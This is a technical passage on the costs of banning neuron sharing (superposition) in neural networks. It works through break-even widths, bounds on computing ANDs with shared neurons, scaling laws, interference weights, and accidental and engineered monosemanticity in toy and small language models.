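For six features, three neurons and a kurtosis of 21, a is 20 and b is 2. A network that represents none of the features has a loss of 120. Three dedicated neurons reduce the loss to 60 and three shared neurons reduce it to 10.9, so the ban on sharing makes the loss five and a half times as high.

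### The break-even width

A monosemantic network can make up for the ban with more neurons. Each additional neuron represents one more feature and lowers the loss by a, so a network with M dedicated neurons has a loss of a(N − M). It draws level with the sharing network when

M = N · a/(a + b)

In the example, this break-even width is 5.45. The sharing network needs three neurons, but the monosemantic network needs six, because five leave a loss of 20, which is still too high. With six, it has one neuron for each feature and no loss.

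| Features | Neurons | Kurtosis | Loss without sharing | Loss with even sharing | Break-even width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 21 | 60 | 10.9 | 5.45 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 21 | 18,000 | 9,474 | 526 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,001 | 900,000 | 17,682 | 982 |

(The losses are comparable only within a row.)

When the features are always present, at a kurtosis of 1.8, the monosemantic network performs better, and even two dedicated neurons do slightly better than three shared ones. The ban doesn't hurt performance in this case, since a well-trained network wouldn't share neurons between features anyway. At a kurtosis of 3, the two arrangements perform equally well.

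When kurtosis is above 3, the number of extra neurons a monosemantic network needs to match a sharing one depends on how many features are present at once. With 1,000 features and a kurtosis of 21, about 86 are present on an average input, nearly as many as there are neurons. Interference is then heavy, and the sharing network removes only 53% of the loss. A monosemantic network needs 5.3 times as many neurons to match it. At a kurtosis of 1,001, fewer than two features are present on average, and the factor is 9.8. As features become rarer, the loss with sharing levels off at Nb, while the loss without sharing keeps growing in proportion to a. The number of neurons the monosemantic network needs therefore approaches N, and the factor approaches N/D, which is ten in this example.

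If the kurtosis k stays fixed while the number of features grows, M/D approaches a second ceiling of (k − 1)/2. At a kurtosis of 21, a monosemantic network never needs more than ten times the width of the sharing network, even with a million features per neuron, because the sharing network also does badly with that many features.

### Features of middling importance

Equal importances make the ban seem to raise the loss a lot, because every feature is a candidate for sharing. The previous section's example had three neurons and six features with importances of 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.05, at a kurtosis of 21. With sharing, the most important feature adds nothing to the loss, the four middle features add 1.82 each, and the ignored last feature adds 20 × 0.05² = 0.05, for a total of about 7.3.

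Without sharing, the three neurons go to the most important feature and two of the four middle ones. The other two middle features each add 20 to the loss, for a total of about 40. The difference in loss between this network and the sharing network comes entirely from the middle features, since both networks treat the first and last features the same way. Adding a fourth neuron to the network without sharing halves its loss to about 20, and a fifth reduces it to 0.05, well below the sharing network's loss.

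The difference is also small compared with how much either network reduces the loss. A network that represented nothing would have a loss of 2,080, of which 2,000 comes from the most important feature. Three dedicated neurons remove 98% of this loss.

Five dedicated neurons are still enough when the features are much rarer. At a kurtosis of 1,800, the loss is about 3,600 with three dedicated neurons, 8.4 with three shared ones, and 4.5 with five dedicated ones. Adding a sixth neuron for the least important feature isn't worthwhile until the kurtosis passes about 3,360, when each feature appears on roughly one input in 1,900.

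Importances in real data may well fall off gradually instead of coming in three levels. In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) studied training on a target where importance falls as a power of a feature's rank. Their inputs follow a normal distribution, so the kurtosis is 3. They proved that, if importance falls steeply enough, a network with too few neurons learns the most important directions one after another, and its remaining loss comes from the directions it has no room for. So at this kurtosis, sharing brings no gain in training, just as it brings none in the formula.

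The same kind of target shows what the ban costs when features are rare. Let the j-th feature have an importance of 1/j, with no end to the list. M dedicated neurons leave a loss of about (k − 1)/M. For the sharing network, write r = (k − 1)/2. By the allocation formula, the first J features each get a full dimension, and those from rank J to rank rJ share. Adding up the capacities gives D = J · r ln r/(r − 1), and the loss is (k − 1) ln r/((r − 1)J). Setting the two losses equal gives

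M/D = (r − 1)²/(r (ln r)²)

At a kurtosis of 21 the factor is only 1.5, so about 153 dedicated neurons match 100 shared ones. With an endless list of equally important features, the factor would be 10. At a kurtosis of 1,001 it is about 13. Estimating the factor for a real network therefore requires knowing how importance is distributed across features, as well as how many features there are and how rare they are, and nobody has measured that distribution of importance.

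### Neurons, connections and activity

The break-even width is measured in neurons, and the ban looks much less demanding when measured in connections. In the example with 1,000 equal features, the sharing network can put ten features into each of its 100 neurons, which takes 1,000 nonzero weights. At a kurtosis of 1,001, the monosemantic network that matches it needs 982 neurons, almost ten times as many, but has slightly fewer connections because each neuron has only one nonzero weight.

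Elhage and colleagues considered an idealised machine that spends computation only on active neurons. On such a machine, splitting a shared neuron into dedicated ones adds computation only when several of its features are present at once, and in those cases sharing would have caused interference. Their preliminary comparisons suggested that sharing is not the best arrangement on this machine, though it becomes as good as dedicated dimensions in the limit. The quadratic network shows the same pattern. At a kurtosis of 21, an average input activates 59 of the 100 shared neurons but only 45 of the 526 dedicated ones. At a kurtosis of 1,001, it activates about 1.8 neurons in either network. In a standard layer, though, every extra neuron adds to the computation.

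### What depends on squaring

Some of these conclusions follow from the general allocation rule alone. A ban removes options, so it can't lower the loss. With increasing returns to capacity, it doesn't raise the loss either. With diminishing returns, it raises the loss whenever the best allocation gives some features a fraction of a dimension, and those are the features it displaces. If the features aren't equally rare, a ban can also take a neuron away from a common feature that had the larger share and give it to a rarer one, because the allocation then depends on the value of whole dimensions.

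The threshold at 3 and the formula for the break-even width apply to the quadratic network, but similar calculations are possible for the bottleneck network. *Emergent phases of superposition* starts with features that each have their own dimension, then places one additional feature opposite an existing one. If features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 when present, and each is present with probability p, ignoring the additional feature adds (4/3)p − p² to the loss, while placing it opposite another adds (4/3)p². Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below 4/7, or about 0.57, which is close to the quadratic network's threshold of p = 0.6.

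The same paper gives an approximate formula for the loss of large bottleneck networks that represent every feature. With 10,000 features, 1,000 dimensions and ten features present on average, it implies that a network without sharing would need about 9.7 times as many dimensions to match that loss. The quadratic formula gives 9.9 for the same case. The approximation is exact only in a limit, so the two numbers may be close partly by luck, but both are near the ceiling of ten.

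Sharing neurons may not help a network that has to compute many separate outputs. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. If each neuron is dedicated to one feature, the network computes half of the outputs perfectly and ignores the rest. Its average loss per feature is then 0.0833, after dividing by the probability p that a feature is active. An earlier network had seemed to beat this figure by sharing neurons, but Bhagat and colleagues traced its advantage to an accidental mixing of other inputs into the target outputs. Without that mixing, and with rare features, the trained network did no better than 50 dedicated neurons.

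Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, confirmed this for features present 2% of the time. Such features have a kurtosis of 90, and the quadratic formula would then give a break-even width of 98 neurons instead of 50. But under squared error the trained network learned only half the features, so a ban on sharing would not have raised its loss.

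They then changed the loss to the average fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. The network now computed all 100 features about equally well, with each neuron serving ten to twelve of them. A network with 50 neurons dedicated to one feature each had a loss 28 times as high, although banning sharing had not raised the loss under the previous function. Sharing also emerged with every other exponent they tried above 2, starting at 2.5.

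Squared error probably discourages sharing here because the network has no ReLU after its output. A shared neuron that responds to one feature also disturbs the outputs for the others, and nothing removes these small errors. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues was also trained on squared error, but it has a ReLU on its outputs, and it did share neurons when features were rare. The quadratic network has only one output, so it doesn't have this problem.

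## How much width sharing saves in computation and as models grow

In the fourth-power experiment of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 50 neurons computed 100 features. Large models may have to compute millions. The number of neurons a layer needs grows with the number of features, at a rate that depends on whether the layer only stores features or also computes new ones.

### Storing features and computing new ones

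A layer stores a feature if a later layer can read it back. If the number of features present at once stays below a fixed limit, a layer can store m features using on the order of log m dimensions. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about random projections.

The number of features present at once is a much tighter constraint than the number that exist. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves this for the ReLU readout of the bottleneck network. With D dimensions and well-spread arrows, the readout almost always identifies the features present if their expected number is at most on the order of D/log m. A readout that has to work for every possible combination of features can handle only about √D at once.

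A network also has to combine old features into new ones, such as "written in French" and "inside a quotation" into "French text inside a quotation". If features are either absent (0) or present (1), one ReLU neuron can compute the logical AND of two features as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The neuron is monosemantic, and a layer built this way needs one neuron for every AND.

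Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, worked out how far sharing can reduce that number. Their network receives a set of binary features and has to output the ANDs of m chosen pairs. They proved that a network able to compute any such list needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. They also constructed a network that needs only on the order of √m · log m neurons. For a million ANDs, these formulas give about 4,500 and 20,000 neurons, compared with a million if each AND has its own. (These figures use logarithms to base 2 and set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so only their rough size means anything.)

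### Why a layer cannot be much narrower

The lower bound comes from counting functions. There are m! orders in which a network could output the ANDs of m fixed pairs of inputs. Each order is a different function, so each needs its own setting of the weights. B bits can distinguish at most 2^B settings, so for most orders the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits.

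A network with a fixed number of n × n weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight can store a number of bits proportional to n². The number of neurons n must therefore grow at least as fast as √(m log m). This argument holds for any activation function, whether or not the inputs and outputs share dimensions.

The bound also holds for networks that make mistakes. Adler and Shavit test the network on m inputs, one for each pair, with only that pair's two features present. On most other inputs with two features present, every AND on the list is 0, so a network that always output 0 would score well. If the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the test inputs, two orders that differ on only a few of them can have the same weights. They therefore keep only orders that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2ε of the test inputs, which leaves at least ((1 − 2ε)m)! orders.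 With errors on 10% of the test inputs, a million ANDs still require about 14.5 million bits.

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every list of ANDs, given the right weights. Shi and colleagues point out that it doesn't constrain a particular function, which may have a much shorter description. A trained language model computes one function, and if that function is very regular, the model could need far fewer parameters than the bound.

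### How shared neurons compute ANDs

In Adler and Shavit's construction, each feature has a code, a random set of about log m neurons, where m is the number of features. For a million features, this is about 20 neurons out of 20,000. The layer's state is the sum of the codes of the features present. Averaging the state over the neurons in a feature's code recovers that feature. The average is about 1 if the feature is present and close to 0 if it is absent, because two random codes rarely share many neurons.

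To compute "French text inside a quotation", the network uses another random set of about 20 neurons, called an output channel, and proceeds as follows:

1. The first weight matrix reads both input features and adds each one to every neuron in the channel. These neurons receive 2 if both features are present, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is.
2. A bias of −1 and a ReLU turn these values into 1, 0 and 0.
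3. The second matrix averages over the channel, which dilutes stray activations from other channels that overlap with it. It then writes the result into a new code for the next layer.
4. Further biases and ReLUs remove the remaining noise, so the output is exact and errors don't build up over many layers.

Reading out a million features and writing them into channels are both linear operations, so one can multiply their matrices together in advance and keep only the 20,000 × 20,000 product. This removes the need for a million neurons in between.

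This scheme works well if each input contributes to few ANDs. An input that contributes to thousands would put noise on thousands of channels. Adler and Shavit therefore use a different method for inputs that contribute to more than m^¼ of the m ANDs (about 32 for a million ANDs). Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later found output channels in small networks trained by gradient descent on AND formulas, so the mechanism can also arise through training.

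The saving depends heavily on how many features are present at once. The construction above assumes at most two. Adler and Shavit's general version allows v features but needs v · 2^v · log m times as many neurons. With three features present and a million ANDs, this factor is about 480, which raises the width from 20,000 to almost ten million neurons, more than one per AND. A better construction might exist, but at this size their proof guarantees a saving only for extremely sparse inputs.

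### Saving neurons without saving parameters

Sharing greatly reduces the number of neurons in this example, but not the number of nonzero weights. A monosemantic AND neuron has two input weights, so a million of them have two million. In the shared network, each AND links two input codes of about 20 neurons each to a channel of 20 neurons, which takes about 800 connections. Together, the connections for all the ANDs fill much of the weight matrix. Adler and Shavit count every entry of the weight matrices as a parameter, including zeros.

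| For a million ANDs of a million inputs | One neuron per AND | Adler and Shavit's construction | Adler and Shavit's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a layer | 1 million | 20,000 | 4,500 |
| Entries in one weight matrix | 1 trillion | 400 million | 20 million |
| Nonzero weights in that matrix | 2 million | Up to 400 million | Up to 20 million |

A cleverer way of sharing might need fewer weights, but it could not reduce storage by much. Adler and Shavit do not make this comparison, but it follows from their counting theorem. A million inputs form about 500 billion possible pairs, so specifying an ordered list of a million pairs takes about 38.9 million bits. For most lists, an error-free network needs at least that much storage. Listing each neuron's two inputs at 20 bits per input describes the monosemantic network in 40 million bits, which is within 3% of the minimum.

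The monosemantic network therefore needs more width, and more arithmetic as a result. A standard program multiplies every entry of a weight matrix, including the zeros, so the million-neuron layer takes a trillion multiplications per input, 2,500 times as many as one matrix of the shared network. A machine that skipped the zeros would need only two million, but real hardware falls far short of this. The quadratic network showed the same contrast on a small scale.

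### When the inputs are already compressed

A monosemantic neuron can work with two weights only if each of its inputs has its own neuron. In a transformer, the architecture of current language models, neurons read from the residual stream, a vector that all the layers read from and add to. The residual stream typically has fewer dimensions than the neuron layers and represents many more features than it has dimensions. A neuron that reads one feature from this shared code needs a weight for every dimension the code uses.

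With Adler and Shavit's sparse codes, an AND neuron would need about 40 input weights instead of two. A million such neurons would have 40 million nonzero weights, still fewer than the 400 million in their shared network. But dense codes take much more computation to read. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied features with random dense directions, where every AND has its own readout unit. They calculated how many dimensions the code needs for the units to give the right answers.

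The required number grows in proportion to s log m, where s is the number of features present, as long as s is much smaller than m. The constant of proportionality ranges from 2 to 16. It is larger if the expected number of wrong outputs must approach zero than if all outputs only need to be right almost every time, because many units fail together on a rare bad input. Tuning the units' thresholds also changes the constant.

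For a million features with 20 present, the more detailed formulas of Li and colleagues give a few thousand dimensions. This is a rough estimate because the formulas are exact only in a limit. Each monosemantic AND neuron would then have a few thousand input weights, and a million such neurons would have billions in total.

So monosemantic neurons need few nonzero weights if the whole network is monosemantic or its codes are sparse, but many if they have to read from a dense shared vector. Making only the neurons of an ordinary transformer monosemantic, while leaving its residual stream as it is, could require more nonzero weights as well as more width.

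### When sharing does save parameters

For some functions, sharing saves parameters too. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that computes the AND of every pair of m features. A million features form 500 billion pairs, so giving each AND its own neuron would take 500 billion neurons and a trillion weights.

The shared network connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so a neuron fires when at least two of its features are present. Averaging the activations of all the neurons connected to both features a and b approximates the AND of a and b. If only a and b are present, each of these neurons has an activation of 1. If a is present with another feature c instead, only the few neurons that are also connected to c fire, so the average is close to the correct value of 0.

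For a fixed number of features present and a fixed error, the width needed grows only as a power of log m if each input feature has its own neuron, and roughly as √m if the inputs are already compressed. Both widths are much smaller than the number of ANDs, and the second is also below Adler and Shavit's lower bound for that many outputs. Shi and colleagues explain that the results don't conflict because the tasks are different. "All pairs" is a single function with a short description, so the weights don't have to encode a long list of choices.

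The proof gives little idea of the saving at realistic sizes. Its bound includes the eighth power of log m, which for a million features comes to about 25 billion neurons before constants. The 500 billion ANDs also share neurons, so a later unit can read one only by averaging over the right set of neurons, and a network that used all the ANDs would need all of those connections.

Hänni and colleagues also constructed networks with many layers. Errors would grow from layer to layer, so they inserted extra layers to reduce the errors in the codes. With a fixed number of features present, these networks need a width of roughly m^⅔ to imitate a circuit with m gates per layer, while Adler and Shavit's constructions need roughly √m.

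Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer makes all pairwise ANDs of its input features readable even when its weights are random. So when researchers can read a combination of two features from a trained layer, they can't conclude that the network learned to compute it or uses it.

### How loss falls with width

The AND constructions describe how many features a layer can handle, not how much a model's predictions improve as it grows. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied that improvement in the bottleneck network, using up to 10,240 features that appeared at different frequencies. In their main series of experiments, the probability that the j-th most common feature is present is proportional to 1/j^α, so a larger α makes frequencies fall more steeply. Inputs contained about one feature on average.

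Liu and colleagues trained the network on the same data with different amounts of sharing, which they controlled through weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With enough weight decay, the vectors for rare features shrink towards zero, and the network represents only about as many features as it has dimensions. They call this weak superposition. Negative weight decay pushes every vector towards a length of 1, and the network represents nearly all the features in overlapping directions, which they call strong superposition. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss.

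Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the model leaves out and is close to 4/3 times the sum of their probabilities, where 4/3 is the average squared value of a feature when it is present. If feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent α above 1 and the list of features is very long, this sum falls as 1/D^(α − 1), where D is the number of dimensions. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

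Under strong superposition, the loss instead fell roughly as 1/D, where D is the width, for a wide range of frequency distributions. Liu and colleagues explain this geometrically: when many arrows of length 1 are spread as evenly as possible in D dimensions, the square of a typical overlap is about 1/D. A feature that is present then causes false readings whose squares are also about 1/D, so doubling the width halves this part of the loss. More features present at once raise the loss in proportion but don't change how it falls with width.

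Word frequencies in natural language have an α of about 1. Suppose 50,000 features have these frequencies. A network that dedicates 1,000 dimensions to the most common ones leaves out 34% of all feature occurrences, and one with 2,000 leaves out 28%. Doubling the width therefore lowers the loss by only 18%, compared with about 50% when features share dimensions.

The 1/D rule doesn't always hold, because at most about D²/2 features can have arrows whose overlaps are all as small as 1/√D, and the remaining features have to overlap more. When frequencies fall steeply, with α above 1.5, these remaining features account for most of the loss, which then falls as 1/D^(2(α − 1)). This is faster than 1/D, and the exponent is exactly twice the one for weak superposition.

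Together these exponents imply that, to match a sharing network, a network without sharing must increase its width as the square of the sharing network's width when α is 1.5 or more, and even faster when α is between 1 and 1.5. This holds until every feature has its own dimension. The break-even factor from the previous section would therefore rise with model size. Adler and Shavit's bound contains a similar square, since n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

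The exponents are less certain than the geometry. Liu and colleagues fitted the rule for the steep case to their experiments rather than deriving it by solving the model. Their network also only has to copy features. The network that Bhagat and colleagues trained to compute ReLUs gained nothing from sharing neurons under the same squared-error loss.

### Output heads of language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the 1/D law in four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They examined the output head, the last weight matrix, which turns the model's final state into a score for each token (a word or piece of a word). The head has one row per token, often more than 50,000 in total, and each row has at most a few thousand dimensions. They treated each token as a feature and found that the average squared overlap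 between rows fell roughly as 1/D, as in the toy model.

They also found that the models' loss, excluding the part that no increase in size removes, fell as 1/D^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 from published results on the Chinchilla models, another family of language models. Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1.

The matching exponents are encouraging for the theory, but the output head is a special case. It must be able to produce every token, so its rows have to overlap when there are more tokens than dimensions. The same may not be true of features inside the model, and the head has no neurons with meanings to inspect. Shi and colleagues caution that the measurements support an interpretation of the head but do not identify why loss falls with size throughout the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts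 how the loss changes when researchers change the width or the feature frequencies.

Larger models in these families are also deeper, so the fitted exponent mixes the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a well-proportioned model balances the two, so the loss due to limited depth should fall at a similar rate. They don't know the formula for the depth-related loss.

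If they are right, superposition makes a model more efficient but also makes its neurons harder to read. They recommend encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones, and point to nGPT, which keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length and trains faster. They interpret the fixed length as similar to their negative weight decay. A designer who wants one meaning per unit would have to discourage superposition and accept a loss that falls more slowly as width grows.

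### Features without a neuron of their own

The allocation rule predicts that rare or minor features share neurons, while the most important ones may have their own dimensions. The evidence from real neurons mostly concerns the minor features. In an early test, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues searched language models for neurons that track particular features. According to Hänni and colleagues' summary, some bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) are represented on a small set of neurons but not on any single one. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues recovered from many neurons is a similar case.

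Both examples fit the economic explanation, since a particular bigram or a rare script affects few predictions. But they don't show that more important features are more likely to have their own neurons. Testing that would require measuring how much each feature reduces the loss, then checking whether the features that reduce it most are more likely to have dedicated neurons. A feature that occurs often isn't necessarily important, because the model might predict nearly as well without it.

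### Does interference harm a trained model?

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured how much individual connections, rather than neurons, contribute to the loss. Working at Anthropic, they trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They then replaced its neurons with 4,096 features that are easier to read. They found these features with a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the neuron layer using features that are rarely active.

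Next they calculated how strongly each token and position affects every feature and every possible output, and how strongly each feature affects every output. They did the same for the connections that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. They call these connections virtual weights because they are products of the model's real weight matrices. There are 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred times the number of real parameters. These weights all pass through the 256 dimensions of the residual stream, so they can't vary independently, and some are side effects of others.

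In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse, and making it large would not help a model that could set each virtual weight separately. Other connections usually outweigh it, so it does little damage.

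Turner and colleagues define interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful, so interference can't help by definition, but they could measure how much harm it does. They removed virtual weights one at a time and recorded the change in loss over about a billion tokens. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, almost half were helpful, meaning their presence lowered the loss on average. Together, the helpful weights lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it. The harmful weights were also mostly weak. Within each type of connection, the most influential helpful weight had at least ten times as much influence on the outputs as any harmful one.

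Interference therefore does harm this model, but only slightly, as one would expect if training shares dimensions only where the benefit exceeds the damage. This doesn't prove that sharing was the best arrangement, because Turner and colleagues did not train a version of the model without sharing.

They also tried to make the expanded model sparse by removing the virtual weights that least influence its outputs. The trained model has a loss of 3.38 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), compared with 8.32 nats for guessing every token with equal probability.

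| Virtual weights kept | Number of weights | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Even the smallest of these versions has about 17 times as many weights as the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the original's parameter count, the model became much worse. Here, unlike in the million-AND example, giving each unit a clearer meaning greatly increased the number of nonzero weights.

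A model trained from the start with one meaning per unit might need far fewer weights. The virtual weights describe a network that learned to use a shared residual stream, and pruning them doesn't let the network learn a different arrangement. The transcoder also left some features polysemantic. Turner and colleagues suspect that other units would give a sparser description. For example, if the model sorts tokens into languages and parts of speech, a few connections between these groups could replace thousands of connections between individual tokens.

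## When polysemantic neurons save nothing

Scherlis and colleagues derived a rule under which features share neurons only where sharing lowers the loss, but they acknowledge that polysemanticity has other causes. Rotated features, for instance, can be separated without extra neurons. Training can also put two features on one neuron by accident while other neurons go unused. In these cases a designer could give each neuron one meaning without adding neurons or raising the loss. An estimate that treated every polysemantic neuron as saving capacity would therefore overstate how much capacity is lost by requiring one meaning per neuron.

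### Collisions at the start of training

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call the accidental kind incidental polysemanticity. A network starts training with random weights, so by chance each feature affects some neurons slightly more than others. If training then strengthens the largest of these weights and removes the rest, each feature ends up on the neuron it affected most at the start. Two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, can therefore end up on the same neuron.

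An earlier write-up of the project, *Incidental polysemanticity*, contains the derivation. It uses a variant of the bottleneck network, with n features and m neurons, where m is at least n:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx)

Every training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. The loss is the squared error plus an L1 penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute activations. This penalty favours putting each feature on a single neuron, because the absolute activations in a vector of length 1 sum to 1 if only one neuron is active, but to √m if the activation is spread evenly over all m neurons.

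For the network to copy its input perfectly, every arrow must have length 1 and no two arrows may have a positive overlap. Giving each feature its own neuron meets both conditions, and so does putting two features on one neuron as an opposite pair. Both arrangements have exactly the same loss, including the penalty, so sharing a neuron doesn't lower the loss here.

During training, the arrow of feature i changes at the rate

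dWᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − Σ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ)

where the sum runs over the other features and constant factors are left out. The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the last shrinks all nonzero weights at the same speed. Without the middle term, weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) grow and smaller ones shrink. This threshold rises as the arrow approaches length 1, so it overtakes one weight after another until only the largest remains.

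The middle term is interference, and it matters when two features have the same leading neuron, which happens with probability 1/m. In half of these collisions, the two leading weights have the same sign, and interference drives one or both of them to zero. In the other half, the signs differ, so the overlap is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, and the features keep sharing the neuron. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair ends up sharing a neuron with probability 1/(2m), so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/(4m).

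This formula predicts that a quarter of the neurons will be polysemantic when there are as many neurons as features, and one in sixteen when there are twice as many. These fractions are the same for networks of any size. The team trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons roughly followed the formula, which predicts 64 in the narrowest networks and 4 in the widest.

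Removing accidental sharing by adding neurons therefore takes a very large number of them. The expected number of shared neurons falls below one only when m exceeds n²/4, which is 250 billion neurons for a million features. Moving a feature requires no extra neurons, because each shared neuron leaves at least one other neuron idle, and transferring one of the two features to the idle neuron leaves the loss unchanged. *Incidental polysemanticity* also proposes, but does not test, a method for ordinary training. The method is to duplicate the shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and train further in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

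The derivation assumes that features never occur together. In the discussion under *Incidental polysemanticity*, one reader predicted that most of the sharing would disappear if features sometimes occurred together. The reply was that unrelated features rarely coincide in practice. When opposite features coincide, they cancel each other, so sharing is slightly worse than using an idle neuron. But small training steps can't undo the sharing, because turning one feature's direction slightly towards an idle neuron raises the L1 penalty in proportion to the turn, while the error falls only with the square of the turn. Accidental sharing could therefore persist even where it raises the loss. It might form less often, though, because interference would also act earlier in training.

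Another limitation is the L1 penalty, which ordinary models rarely use. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect, and Shi and colleagues regard the mechanism as established in simplified settings. The penalty also complicates efforts to remove polysemanticity. Elhage and colleagues used a similar one to remove superposition, so a penalty on activations can remove the sharing that saves space and also fix accidental sharing in place.

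### Equal losses with very different neurons

Training can also end in several different solutions that perform equally well. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied this in a network that has to recover features from a compressed input. Each of the 512 features is present on one input in 64, with a strength between 0 and 1, so an average input contains eight. A fixed random matrix compresses the 512 values into 64 numbers. The network passes these through a layer of ReLU neurons and outputs an estimate of all 512 features. Its loss is the squared error.

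Because the features were known, Jermyn and colleagues could present each one alone and record which neurons fired. They called a neuron monosemantic if its strongest feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total activation across all features. Most of their networks had 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features.

They then varied only the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. The networks reached practically the same loss, but those with higher learning rates had many more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold. At low rates, many neurons fired for most of the features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what those neurons computed.

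The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had small positive biases. As in the bottleneck network, a negative bias removes weak interference, which here means the false signals that compression produces for absent features.

Jermyn and colleagues used this pattern to steer training. They started all the biases near −1, so low that no neuron fired. A network in this state cannot learn, because small changes to its weights don't affect its output. They therefore made the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire and the network could learn. They turned the decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a loss comparable to that of networks trained normally. The best network trained with an L1 penalty was about as monosemantic, but too strong a penalty made performance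 worse.

Two other tasks gave similar results. One was to produce a different random compression of the same features. The other was to compute absolute values, and the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss on it. Steering was harder on the absolute-value task and worked only with a high learning rate or a slow decay of the biases. Some of the sharing raised the loss on this task, and training failed to find the better arrangement.

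### What the remaining polysemantic neurons compute

Even the most monosemantic networks kept some polysemantic neurons, which fired for a large share of the features. There were one or two more of these neurons than input numbers: 65 with 64 input numbers, 33 with 32, and 130 with 128.

Together, these neurons performed one almost linear operation, which slightly raised the estimate for every feature in proportion to its apparent strength. The monosemantic neurons output zero for weak signals, which are mostly false. But a weak signal is sometimes real, so the best estimate is a little above zero, and the polysemantic neurons supply this correction. The operation comes close to copying all 512 features through 64 dimensions. A perfect version would reproduce each feature at an average of 64/512, or 0.125, of its strength, and the measured slopes ranged from 0.09 to 0.16. Additional neurons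 can't improve much on this because the input has only 64 dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues could explain why the number of polysemantic neurons is close to the number of dimensions, but not why it is always slightly higher.

These neurons would seem impossible to interpret one at a time, but as a group they have a simple function. Replacing them with dedicated neurons might not make the network any easier to understand.

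For the features with two monosemantic neurons, the network also used the second one. A single ReLU neuron allows one bend in the curve that maps a feature's apparent strength to the network's estimate. With two bends, the output can stay at zero for weak signals, rise steeply through the doubtful range and then follow strong signals closely. When Jermyn and colleagues made the features rarer, false signals became less common, and the first bend moved from a strength of about 0.4 to about 0.3.

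### When neurons become scarce

The finding that monosemanticity does not increase the loss comes from networks with more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons and compared networks whose biases started negative with ones whose biases started around zero.

| Neurons, for 512 features | Loss of the more monosemantic networks |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable |
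| 256, 384 and 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

Jermyn and colleagues say the intervention doesn't increase the loss even when there are fewer neurons than features, but it raised the loss slightly at 256 and 384 neurons. Banning sharing entirely would probably raise it more, because the steered networks still contained polysemantic neurons. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity is how a network handles having too few neurons for its task. This agrees with the economic explanation, although the equal losses at the smallest widths are harder to explain.

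Rarer features led to more sharing of neurons in the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues, but here they generally led to less. There were neurons to spare, and the crowding was in the compressed input. Monosemantic neurons began to disappear when an average input contained 16 features, and almost none were left when it contained 128, twice the number of input dimensions. Rare features also reduced monosemanticity at times, because they took longer to learn and the biases had decayed too far before learning began. Slowing the decay helped.

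Doubling the neurons from 512 to 1,024 doubles the arithmetic but barely improves the loss. The extra neurons mostly make the network more monosemantic.

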